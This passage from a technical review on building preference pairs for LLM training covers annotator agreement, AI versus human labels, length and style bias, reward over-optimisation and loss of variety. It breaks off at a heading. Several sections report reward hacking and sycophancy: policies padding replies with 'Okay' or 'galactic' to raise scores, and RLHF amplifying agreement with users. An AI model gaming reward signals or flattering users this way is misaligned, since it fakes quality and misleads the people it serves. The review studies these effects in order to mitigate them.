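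A model trained to write a reason before its verdict was less accurate than one trained only to name the better response, which was 90.0% accurate. Wang and colleagues suggest that judging two responses at once is harder than scoring each one, and they warn that their set of reasons is small and free-form.

Recording the strength of preferences made little difference to DPO. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct reached length-controlled win rates of 40.4% with the ordinary loss and 41.0% with the multiplied loss, each with a standard error of about 1.7 points.

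### How often people agree

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues gave annotators paid training and feedback on their choices, and dismissed the least accurate. Annotators could also discuss difficult cases with the researchers in a chat room. Even so, two annotators comparing the same summaries agreed only 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers themselves agreed with each other 73% of the time on one set of comparisons.

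The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries were random samples from one policy trained with reinforcement learning, and about 80% of the time when one was sampled from a model and the other was written by a person. Two random responses from the same policy are thus among the hardest pairs for people to judge, which is a reason to choose the best and worst responses when all of them are on-policy.

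Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, less than the 81% expected if each annotator had an independent 72% chance of matching the researchers on every comparison. The shortfall suggests that some comparisons are hard for everyone, or that annotators share tastes the researchers do not. Agreement among the researchers rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed, so at least some of their disagreement came from details that one of them had missed.

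In open-ended conversation, more of the disagreement comes from taste. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators favoured different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. Under this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it. They then examined a sample of the disagreements by hand. The table shows the percentage of disagreements with each of the main causes, and one disagreement can have several.

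| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38 | 44 |
| Formatting, such as lists and headings | 20 | 32 |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20 | 22 |
| Taste in creative writing | 14 | 22 |
| Technical level | 10 | 10 |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14 | 24 |

In a fifth of the MultiPref disagreements, both responses declined the request and the annotators differed over which refusal was better. In both datasets, a minority of disagreements arose because some annotators overlooked a mistake or took it less seriously than others did.

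A reward model trained on majority votes does not receive this information. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict combined ratings, and its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed on the better one and by 1.34 points when they were strongly divided. A best-vs-worst rule would treat both cases as clear preferences.

### Human and AI labels compared

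Liu and colleagues measured how well different labelling methods reproduced a set of carefully checked human labels. The annotators who made those labels could consult search engines and LLMs but made the final decisions themselves.

| Labelling method | Agreement on objective pairs (%) | Agreement on subjective pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs alone | 75 | 63 |
| People without LLM tools | 81 | 76 |
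| LLMs with human curation | 87 | 77 |
| The same, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples | 93 | 84 |

LLMs were closest to people on objective questions, where the task is often to check a fact or run code. Liu and colleagues found them more reliable than non-expert annotators for mathematics and programming. On subjective questions, LLMs trailed unaided people by 13 points. The comparison somewhat favors the human-guided methods, which used labels produced in the same way as the ones they had to reproduce.

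Agreement with people matters only if it leads to better models. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) found that reinforcement learning worked about as well with AI labels as with human labels for summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. Having the LLM score responses directly during reinforcement learning, without first training a reward model on its labels, worked even better.

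In later work on reward models, human labels had a clearer advantage, but only when the annotators had help. Liu and colleagues started with a reward model trained on a small, clean dataset and added public preference pairs filtered in different ways. Filtering by LLMs alone raised the model's average score over several benchmarks by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points. In a separate experiment, they varied the help that annotators received.

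| What annotators had | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two responses | +0.4 |
| Also LLM-written notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, LLMs and detailed instructions | +3.2 |

Each group used different pairs, and the choice of pairs alone could shift the score by up to 0.6 points. The gain from unaided annotators was therefore too small to distinguish from zero, as was the gain from LLMs alone. Annotators with good tools and enough time to check did improve the score.

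These LLM labels came mostly from models released in 2024 and 2025, and Liu and colleagues could not afford to run the strongest reasoning models on the whole dataset. Current models are far more capable, so the gap may have narrowed, at least for questions with checkable answers. It may close more slowly where the right label depends on what people like.

### Why uncertain labels help from people and hurt from models

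Discarding low-confidence pairs improved the reward model in *West-of-N*, where a model had labelled the pairs, but not in Stiennon and colleagues' work with human labels. Their annotators recorded on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. For each annotator, the researchers found the confidence level above which the annotator's labels matched the researchers' own 80% of the time. Labels below that level were less useful for training, but including them still made the reward model more accurate. Leaving out the less reliable annotators did not help either.

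Human labels on close calls may be more informative than a model's, as Pace and colleagues suggested. For example, suppose that for each of 100 similar pairs, 55% of people would prefer the more detailed response. If a different person labels each pair, about 55 labels favour the detailed response and 45 favour the other. A reward model trained on these labels learns a reward difference of $\log(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$, which correctly describes a weak preference.

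If a teacher model estimates a 0.55 probability that people prefer the detailed response, it will choose that response all 100 times. The student then sees unanimous labels and learns a strong preference that people don't have. If the teacher's estimate is slightly off, at 0.48, all 100 labels favour the wrong response. Human errors on close calls partly cancel out, but a small error in the teacher's estimate can flip every label. Discarding pairs near 0.5 removes the cases where this is most likely. Training the student on the teacher's probability instead of a yes-or-no label would also reduce the problem.

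Uncertain human labels still contain much less information than confident ones. By the usual measure from information theory, a label that is right with probability $q$ contains

$$1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits about which response is better. That is 0.28 bits at 80% and 0.03 bits at 60%. Ten labels of the weaker kind are worth about one of the stronger kind, but they are worth something and, unlike synthetic pairs, cost a lot to replace.

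Developers may still have reason to discard some human labels. Filtering for wide score gaps improved Lin and colleagues' policies but barely changed their reward models' accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues measured reward model accuracy, so the two findings are compatible.

Removing the labels of careless annotators can also help. *Users as Annotators* (2025) simulated 400 users who each supplied 30 to 50 labels, and DPO worked better with labels from attentive users only, although the size of the gain varied. Stiennon and colleagues had already screened their annotators and dismissed the worst, which probably explains why a further filter of this kind did not help them.

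### Combining people and models

The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes AI labels as an inexpensive but possibly biased substitute for human ones. Adding more AI labels reduces random error but not the bias, so a smaller set of human labels is most valuable where it can reveal or correct that bias.

*RLTHF* (2025) sends people only the pairs that an LLM probably mislabelled. The LLM first labels the whole dataset from general instructions. The method then trains a reward model on these labels and uses the distribution of its scores to find groups of pairs that the LLM probably labelled correctly and groups that it probably got wrong. People correct labels in the latter groups, and the process repeats. This aims to match the quality of a fully human-labelled dataset with a small part of the work. It depends on the reward model's scores revealing where the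 LLM was wrong. If the LLM makes the same mistake consistently, the reward model may learn it too, in which case the scores won't flag those pairs and people won't see them.

Developers can also use models to filter data before people label it. *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling* proposes collecting prompts, generating responses, filtering them automatically, and then asking people for labels. Annotators spend less time on uninformative pairs, but they never see what the filter removed.

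#### Skywork-Reward-V2

The largest documented dataset with a mixed design is Liu and colleagues' collection of 40 million preference pairs, which they gathered from public sources and then checked.

In the first, people labelled a relatively small "gold" set with the help of search engines and LLMs, while LLMs labelled a larger "silver" set. In each of the eight rounds that followed, the researchers trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. They then retrieved unchecked pairs similar to the gold pairs, taking more where the model did worse: eight for each gold pair it put in the wrong order, and $8(1-p)$, rounded up, for each one it ordered correctly with probability $p$. A pair ordered correctly with 90% confidence therefore led to only one more.

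LLMs labelled the retrieved pairs. Each prompt included up to eight similar pairs with human labels to guide the LLM's decision. Each LLM answered several times, and the researchers combined answers from different LLMs to reduce any one model's bias. When human annotators could not decide which response was better, the researchers left the pair out.

The second stage extended this to tens of millions of pairs without further human work. The researchers trained another reward model on the human labels alone. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with this model and with either the LLM judges or the best reward model from the first stage. They also tried reversing the labels of the rejected pairs.

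To test these decisions, they asked people to judge a random sample. People agreed with 86% of the labels the procedure kept and 92% of those it reversed. When two older reward models made the same decisions together, agreement was 71% and 60%.

The researchers also repeated the first stage without human guidance. The table shows the reward model's average benchmark score after eight rounds. Without any filtering, the score was 72.2.

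| Who checked the labels | Keeping only confirmed pairs | Also reversing rejected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs guided by human labels | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| LLMs and a reward model alone | 74.2 | 74.5 |

Reversing labels helped only with human guidance. When a model disagrees with a label, the pair may well be doubtful, but establishing that the opposite label is right requires more accuracy than identifying a doubtful pair.

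The final 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. On a private test set, it agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. It also produced better policies in reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 40.9 on four conversation benchmarks when trained with this reward model, and 34.4 when trained with an older one more than three times as large.

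The quality of the pairs mattered more than their number. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the starting data brought almost no improvement, while 290,000 checked pairs were enough to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. The human work still took about nine months, and the annotators prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs, so the labels may represent minority tastes poorly.

### Models that score their own responses

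The policy itself is the cheapest scorer. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model rated its own responses from 0 to 5, and Lee and colleagues showed that a policy could improve on its SFT starting point even when that SFT model supplied the labels. This is possible because judging a response can be easier than writing it. For example, a model that solves a problem in one attempt out of four may still recognise the successful attempt.

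Small models are poor at giving themselves numerical ratings, however. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, instead ask the model whether a response is suitable and compare the probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

Garg and colleagues used the model's scores to pair the best response with the worst for DPO. In one example, the model gave a correct Fibonacci program a score of 0.67 and a faulty version 0.35. The researchers compared this scoring method with numerical self-ratings on RewardBench.

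| Model | Accuracy with yes-or-no probability (%) | Accuracy with numerical rating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 71.5 | 24.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 69.1 | 31.9 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 78.1 | 17.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 77.7 | 49.8 |

The low figures in the last column fall below the 50% that guessing would give because the models often gave both responses the same rating, and a tie counts as a failure. The ratings failed to separate many pairs rather than systematically favoring the worse response. Best-vs-worst pairing would discard a prompt whose responses all tie, so coarse self-ratings waste data more than they corrupt it. Ties almost never occur when the score is a probability. Garg and colleagues also searched for the most effective prompts for their method, which may account for some of its lead.

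After DPO, policies trained with labels from some LLM judges performed about as well as policies trained with labels from a strong reward model. But models specialised for mathematics were poor judges even of mathematics, so a model that is good at a task isn't necessarily good at scoring responses to it.

#### Self-preference

A judge may also rate text from its own model above equally good text from others, a tendency known as self-preference. A uniform bonus for the judge's own model would not change the order of two responses from the same policy, but it would matter in a mixed pool such as UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated its own responses alongside those of other models. The bonus may not be uniform, though. If a policy gives higher scores to its own most typical responses, training on the resulting pairs will push it further towards such responses.

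Wang and colleagues found a related effect in reward models. They compared their own model, trained on human labels, with a Skywork model whose training data included pairs judged by GPT-4. On the parts of RewardBench with human labels, the two models scored within 2.2 points of each other. On the parts labeled by GPT-4, the Skywork model scored 10.8 to 19.2 points higher, probably because it had learned GPT-4's particular preferences along with more general ones.

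A policy trained on a judge's labels can pick up that judge's preferences, and a test graded by the same judge will then overstate how much the policy has improved. Pace and colleagues took their AI labels from PaLM 2 because they used GPT-4 to evaluate their policies. Many experiments lack this separation because they train on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated, and test on AlpacaEval 2, which a version of GPT-4 grades.

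## Length, style and scoring errors in the selected pairs

Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one selects for everything that raises a response's score. That includes quality, but it can also include length, formatting, a flattering tone and the scorer's mistakes. Sampling more responses per prompt increases the difference between the chosen and rejected responses in all of these.

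### How selection widens differences in length

Suppose a scorer's rating is

$$s = q + \tfrac12\,\ell$$

where quality $q$ and length $\ell$ are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. One unit of length is then one standard deviation, and the rating has a variance of $1 + \tfrac14 = 1.25$. A response with rating $s$ has an average quality of $s/1.25 = 0.8s$ and an average length of $0.5s/1.25 = 0.4s$. With five samples, the average score gap between the best and the worst is $2.33 \times \sqrt{1.25} \approx 2.60$, so the two differ by about 2.1 in quality and 1.0 in length.

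| N | Difference in quality | Difference in length | Pairs in which the chosen response is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 65% |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 78% |
| 64 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 95% |

The ratio of quality to length is two to one at every N, so sampling more responses enlarges the length bias without increasing it relative to quality. However, length predicts the chosen response more reliably as N grows. With 64 samples, a policy that had only learned to prefer longer responses would order 95% of the pairs correctly. DPO can also make a feature far more pronounced than it is in the chosen responses, as it did with bold headings, so a modest difference in length may grow during training.

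The example assumes that extra length adds no value. Real responses are sometimes longer because they contain more of what the user needs, and developers can't easily tell how much of a length difference comes from that.

### Rare flaws that earn the top score

The ratio stays fixed because the score is a simple sum of normal variables. It gets worse if a few responses exploit a flaw in the scorer. Suppose 1% of a policy's responses contain something that always earns the top score, whatever their quality. The best-scoring of N responses will be one of these if any of the N is, which has probability $1 - 0.99^N$. That is about 5% with 5 samples, 47% with 64 and 87% with 200.

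In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a formula that covers both examples. Let $g(y)$ measure any trait of a response, such as its length or whether it flatters the user, and let $U(y)$ be the share of the policy's responses that score no higher than $y$. Picking the best of N changes the average of the trait by

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(g(y),\,U(y)^{N-1}\big)$$

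For the rare flaw, this equals $1 - 0.99^N - 0.01$, the increase over the original 1%. As N grows, $U^{N-1}$ approaches zero for all but the highest-scoring responses, so only flaws that put responses at the very top of the range keep becoming more common among the chosen responses. A flaw that lifts responses only to the 90th percentile is about 3.3 times as common among the chosen responses as among all sampled responses at N = 5, but it nearly disappears from the chosen responses at N = 64.

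Training can amplify them further. In the earlier example, a fully trained DPO policy matches the best of 41 samples after training on the best of five. About 34% of its responses would have the flaw, compared with only 5% of the chosen responses.

If the scorer also mistakenly gives the lowest score to 1% of responses, the chance that at least one response in the pair is scored wrongly is about 10% at N = 5, 73% at N = 64 and 98% at N = 200. The guarantee in *West-of-N* does not protect against such errors.

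In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, using the lowest-scored response as the rejected one was probably a greater problem than using the highest-scored response as the preferred one, since changing only the rejected response improved the policy. That change probably would not have worked if most of the highest-scored responses had been badly flawed.

### Over-optimised reward models

Over-optimisation means pursuing a score so far that true quality stops improving or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed a known standard of quality, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This model labelled 100,000 pairs, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then picked the response with the highest proxy score among N responses and looked up its gold score.

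The gold score of the selected response followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log N - \tfrac{N-1}{N}}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence for best-of-N. The gold score rises until $d = a/(2b)$ and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this form using samples of up to 1,000 responses, then confirmed it with samples of up to 60,000.

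The gold score declines slowly after its peak because $d$ grows slowly with N. The value of $d$ is 0.90 at N = 5, 1.78 at N = 64 and 2.07 at N = 200. If the gold score peaks at 64 samples, for example, five samples give 75% of the maximum gain and 200 samples give 97%. Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak and reduced the decline. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

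A mixture like the one in the length example cannot explain why the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues point out that when the proxy score is true quality plus independent normal noise, a higher proxy score always means higher quality on average. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They had seen this in other experiments, where policies wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

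Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) updated this work in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* to measure how the best achievable result depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion and were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They searched up to 8,192 responses per prompt and recorded each proxy's highest average gold score at any N. With $M$ comparisons, this peak rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, so each tenfold increase in data added slightly less than the one before. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well ($R^2$ of 0.990, compared with 0.992), but $M$ itself fitted much worse (0.571).

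They also prove that, if true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain in reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence from the original policy and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. For best-of-N, $K$ grows like $\log N$, so the largest useful N increases roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. At N = 5, $K$ is only 0.8. A reward model trained on thousands of relevant comparisons should support far more than five samples by this measure.

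Neither study tested preference pairs. Their results apply to the chosen response and don't show how reliably the scorer identifies the worst one. Both studies also treat the gold model's preferences as correct, so they don't measure human bias.

### Length in preference data

No published study appears to have measured how differences in length or style change with N in best-vs-worst pairs. *PIKA* (2025) provides the nearest evidence, from 5,000 prompts with five responses each. The reward model's preferred response was the longest in 30.8% of cases, compared with the 20% expected if length made no difference. The correlation between length and score was 0.31, while in the worked example it is 0.45.

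The size of the bias varies widely between datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found almost no difference in length in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. The pairs that Curci and colleagues made from a large and a small model are at the other extreme.

| Pairs | Who or what ordered them | Length of the chosen and rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | People | 956 and 940 characters on average |
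| OLMo 2 1B's original data | LLM judge | Chosen longer in 55% of pairs; median difference 64 characters |
| *PIKA*, five responses per prompt | Reward model | 5,343 and 4,969 characters on average |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | Model size | Chosen longer in 81% of pairs; median difference 524 characters |

Two responses of similar length can still differ in style. Curci and colleagues also examined such pairs from two OLMo 2 models. A simple classifier could tell the two models' responses apart by their style, and training on these pairs gave poor results.

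An LLM judge can introduce a length bias even when the responses stay the same. Geng and colleagues labelled the same responses twice, once by model size and once with GPT-4o. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer. People can have this bias too. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred responses to clinical questions were systematically longer but not safer.

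### Format, jargon, vagueness and flattery

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes exploiting such surface features as the most common form of reward hacking. A policy can add a list or a compliment more easily than it can improve its reasoning.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) measured five of these biases in reward models and LLM judges: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The researchers then compared the majority verdicts with the choices of four reward models and three LLM judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

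Reward models scored the exaggerated version higher in more than 60% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4%. They disagreed with people most often on jargon and vagueness, more than half the time. LLM judges chose the more sycophantic response in about 75% to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people.

A strong preference for a feature isn't always a mistake. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, and reward models disagreed with people in only about 15% of these pairs.

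Part of the bias may come from the public preference dataset on which all four reward models were trained. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from it, when only one response had a list, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The reward models seem to have amplified these moderate tendencies. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's.

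Shapira and colleagues explain when such a bias makes a policy more sycophantic. Under weak optimisation, the policy agrees with false beliefs more often if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under strong optimisation, extreme scores matter more, so a few agreeing responses with very high scores can make the policy more sycophantic even if correcting responses score higher on average. The change is small when the policy nearly always corrects the user, because the samples then contain few agreeing responses to select. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common and changed the policy's behaviour in every configuration.

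### Correcting for length

The simplest fix is to limit how much the two lengths may differ, as LLM-jp-4's developers do. In the worked example with five samples, discarding every pair whose lengths differ by more than one standard deviation keeps about 43% of the pairs and cuts the average difference in length from 1.0 to 0.2 standard deviations. The chosen response is still longer in about 64% of the remaining pairs, because the limit applies equally whichever response is longer.

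Developers can also correct the scores before selecting the pair. In the example, subtracting $\ell/2$ would remove the bias. With real data, they have to estimate the correction, and if they count every win by a longer response as bias, they will also penalise responses that needed the extra length.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested a published correction that removes the average relationship between length and score. Over all AlpacaEval responses, it reduced the average absolute correlation between the two from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-vs-worst pairing compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter responses. For three of them, this new bias was stronger than the original one. On GSM8K, all five favoured longer responses after the correction. Using the corrected scores to pick the best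 of several solutions lowered accuracy by 3.6 points for one reward model.

Developers can also leave the pairs unchanged and correct the training loss. *BA-DPO* (2026) compares several ways of doing this on the human preferences in MultiPref. Ordinary DPO lengthened responses by 96 tokens for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and by 68 tokens for one with 8 billion. R-DPO, which adds a length term to the loss, removed 77% to 89% of that increase but overcorrected, so the policy began to prefer the shorter response. SamPO, which compares equal numbers of tokens from both responses, produced even longer responses than DPO. The paper's own method learns the size of the correction during training. The resulting correction was smaller than one estimated by treating every win by the longer response as bias, and it shortened responses less than R-DPO did.

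Human preferences do not provide a correct target length, so a shorter policy is not necessarily a better one.

### Using several scorers

Developers can combine several scorers in the hope that their errors differ, but how much this helps depends on how they combine the scores. Suppose three scorers each have an independent 1% chance of giving a response an undeserved top score. If developers average the scores and the undeserved bonus is very large, an error by one scorer is enough for a response to win, and about 3% of responses have such an error. The chance of selecting one of them is 14% at N = 5 and 86% at N = 64, compared with 5% and 47% for a single scorer. Taking the median score is much safer, because two of the three scorers must then make the error on the same response, which reduces the chance at N = 64 to about 2%.

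These figures hold only if the errors are independent. Scorers trained on similar data often share biases, and people can too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that annotators who work under the same conditions may develop the same bias, which checking their agreement will not reveal. *BA-DPO* reports a case in which annotators shared a preference for longer responses, so a method designed to handle disagreement between them changed neither response length nor the bias.

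Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles (groups of reward models) reduced over-optimisation. The title of one of these papers says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. Running three scorers of the same size also takes three times as much compute as running one.

### Training on deliberate exceptions

Developers can reduce a reward model's bias toward a feature such as jargon by training it on pairs in which the response that exaggerates the feature is rejected. After Bharadwaj and colleagues added such pairs to the training data, reward models' preferences differed from people's in 32.5% of cases, down from 39.4%. The average difference between how often the models and people preferred the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same.

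A gentler version of the same idea uses ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in a feature that should not matter. Labeling each response as the better one equally often teaches the policy to ignore that feature. Adding ordinary preference pairs from the same source would not have this effect, because they contain the same misleading pattern.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, study which ties are most useful. Let $m$ be the difference between the policy's implicit rewards ($\beta h_\theta$) for the two responses. The average DPO loss over both labels is

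$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

and its derivative is $\tfrac12\tanh(m/2)$. When the policy is already indifferent, $m$ is zero and the tie has no effect. At $m = 0.2$ the derivative is 0.05, and at $m = 2$ it is 0.38. The method therefore trains the policy on the ordinary pairs first, measures $m$ for every available tie, and keeps the ties where it is furthest from zero. It then trains a new policy on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties together. Measuring $m$ only requires running the policy and the reference model on each response.

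They tested this on Llama 3.2 1B with two tasks. In one, the policy recommended a hotel, and irrelevant details such as the building's age correlated with the better choice in the training data. In the other, safe responses usually contained more emojis than unsafe ones. The test data reversed both patterns, so a policy that relied on them would do badly. The table shows accuracy after training with 500 ties.

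| Task | Random ties (%) | Selected ties (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6 | 92.1 |
| Emojis | 59.3 | 68.4 |

On the hotel data, 300 selected ties worked better than 750 random ones. Making the ties is the harder part in practice. Removing emojis leaves the rest of a response intact, but it is difficult to shorten an answer without making it better or worse. Moya and colleagues assume that developers already have a suitable set of ties.

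Developers also can't simply use the responses that a biased scorer rates equally. In the worked example, if two responses have the same score but different lengths, the longer one must be worse, because its length made up for its lower quality.

### Penalties for flaws found during training

Ties and length corrections only work on biases that developers already know about. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes Dynalize, a method designed for reinforcement learning that looks for flaws while the policy is training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's responses and their scores, looks for questionable habits that the reward model seems to favour, and can add one to a list of penalties. A smaller judge then checks every new response against the list, and each match lowers the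 reward by 0.5. The method drops a penalty once the policy's responses no longer trigger it.

Researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps on counselling conversations and on short stories. Separate benchmarks measured the quality of the results.

| Task | Training | Highest benchmark score | Score after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
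| Counselling | With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories | With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A single reply that starts with "Okay" is harmless and the repetition only shows across many replies, so a scorer that rates one response at a time is unlikely to mark it down.

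Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the counselling reward model. To the original 30,000 or so pairs, they added about 15,000 in which a high-scoring response without the discovered flaws was preferred to one with them. The new reward model was about as accurate on test pairs as the old one (78.6% compared with 78.5%), and the policy soon exploited it too, mostly in new ways.

Developers who build preference pairs could borrow the idea by inspecting a sample of chosen responses and penalising suspicious habits before the final selection. But with a fixed dataset, they would miss any habit that appears only after training begins. The method can only penalise a flaw that has already started to spread, and it is fairly expensive because the judge has to read every response.

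### When one correction creates another bias

Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one bias often shifts optimization pressure to another. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using a Skywork reward model and subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token. The table compares results without the penalty and with the strongest penalty, averaged over four runs.

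| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but it also made the model more confident and much less accurate on open-ended questions. Accuracy on the multiple-choice MMLU benchmark did not change. The proposed explanation is that short answers contain less hedging, and reward models tend to score unhedged answers highly. The experiment does not rule out another possible cause, that the model had less space to work out the facts in a shorter answer.

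The same shift can occur when developers select pairs. Suppose the score is $q + \tfrac12\ell + \tfrac12 c$, where $c$ is how confident a response sounds. Suppose also that longer responses tend to sound less confident (a correlation of −0.5). The table shows the average difference between the best and worst of five responses, in standard deviations.

| Trait | Original score | Score without the length term |
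|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Length | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Confidence | 0.5 | 1.0 |

After the correction, the chosen responses are shorter than the rejected ones, but the difference in confidence has doubled and quality has not improved. Someone who checked only whether the scorer still rewarded length would count the correction as a success.

Sycophancy could increase in a similar way. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people who described a personal conflict in which other readers had judged them to be at fault. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, so a length penalty could favour them. In the GRPO experiment, however, sycophancy did not change significantly.

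They prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the true quality of every response is known. The outcome also depends on which responses the policy tends to write, which a fixed set does not show. They also surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases and found none with enough evidence to establish success. Five had at least one setting in which true quality fell. Twelve others showed that the trained policy had improved but did not check whether other biases had grown.

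They recommend testing each correction with at least two starting policies, either by training them or by picking the best of N responses, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy together. Developers who use best-vs-worst pairing can do part of this with little extra work, because they already have the selected responses and can compare these traits in the chosen and rejected ones before and after the correction. They would still need to check the trained policy.

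## Loss of variety in responses and preferences

Pairing the best response with the worst can also reduce variety in two ways. The trained policy may give fewer kinds of answer to the same prompt, which matters for fiction, brainstorming and problems that take several attempts. The preference data may also reflect only one taste when users have several, and the policy will then serve some users badly.

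### How a slight preference removes a style

Suppose a policy writes in two styles, A and B, equally often and equally well, but the scorer always gives A 7.1 and B 7.0. With five samples, the chosen response is in style A unless all five are in style B, so it is in style A $1-0.5^5 \approx 97\%$ of the time. The rejected response is in style B equally often. B is never preferred to A, since A is preferred to B in 94% of pairs and both responses share a style in the other 6%.

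DPO uses only the order of the two scores, so a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 5 points. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training stops early, when the loss for these pairs has fallen from 0.69 to 0.47. The two responses' $h_\theta$ values then differ by 5. If the same change applies to every response in the two styles, the odds of A over B have risen by a factor of $e^5 \approx 148$. The policy then writes B less than 1% of the time, and further training makes B even rarer.

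Reinforcement learning on the scores themselves would preserve more of B. A reward gap of $\Delta$ multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, so with a gap of 0.1 and the same $\beta$, the best policy would still produce B 27% of the time. But a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model (a small $\beta$) has a similar effect to discarding the scores. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that the lower-scoring kind of response disappears as the penalty approaches zero, however small the gap.

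A minimum score gap of half a point would prevent the problem in this example, because developers would discard every pair. It helps less when responses also vary in quality. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 and style A still adds 0.1. Among pairs that contain both styles, the odds that A is chosen are $e^{0.1g}$, where $g$ is the score gap. With five samples, A is chosen in about 56% of these pairs. Requiring a wider gap would slightly increase that share. By the DPO formula, a policy that learned only the style difference from these pairs would write A about 91% of the time.

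### How much variety models lose

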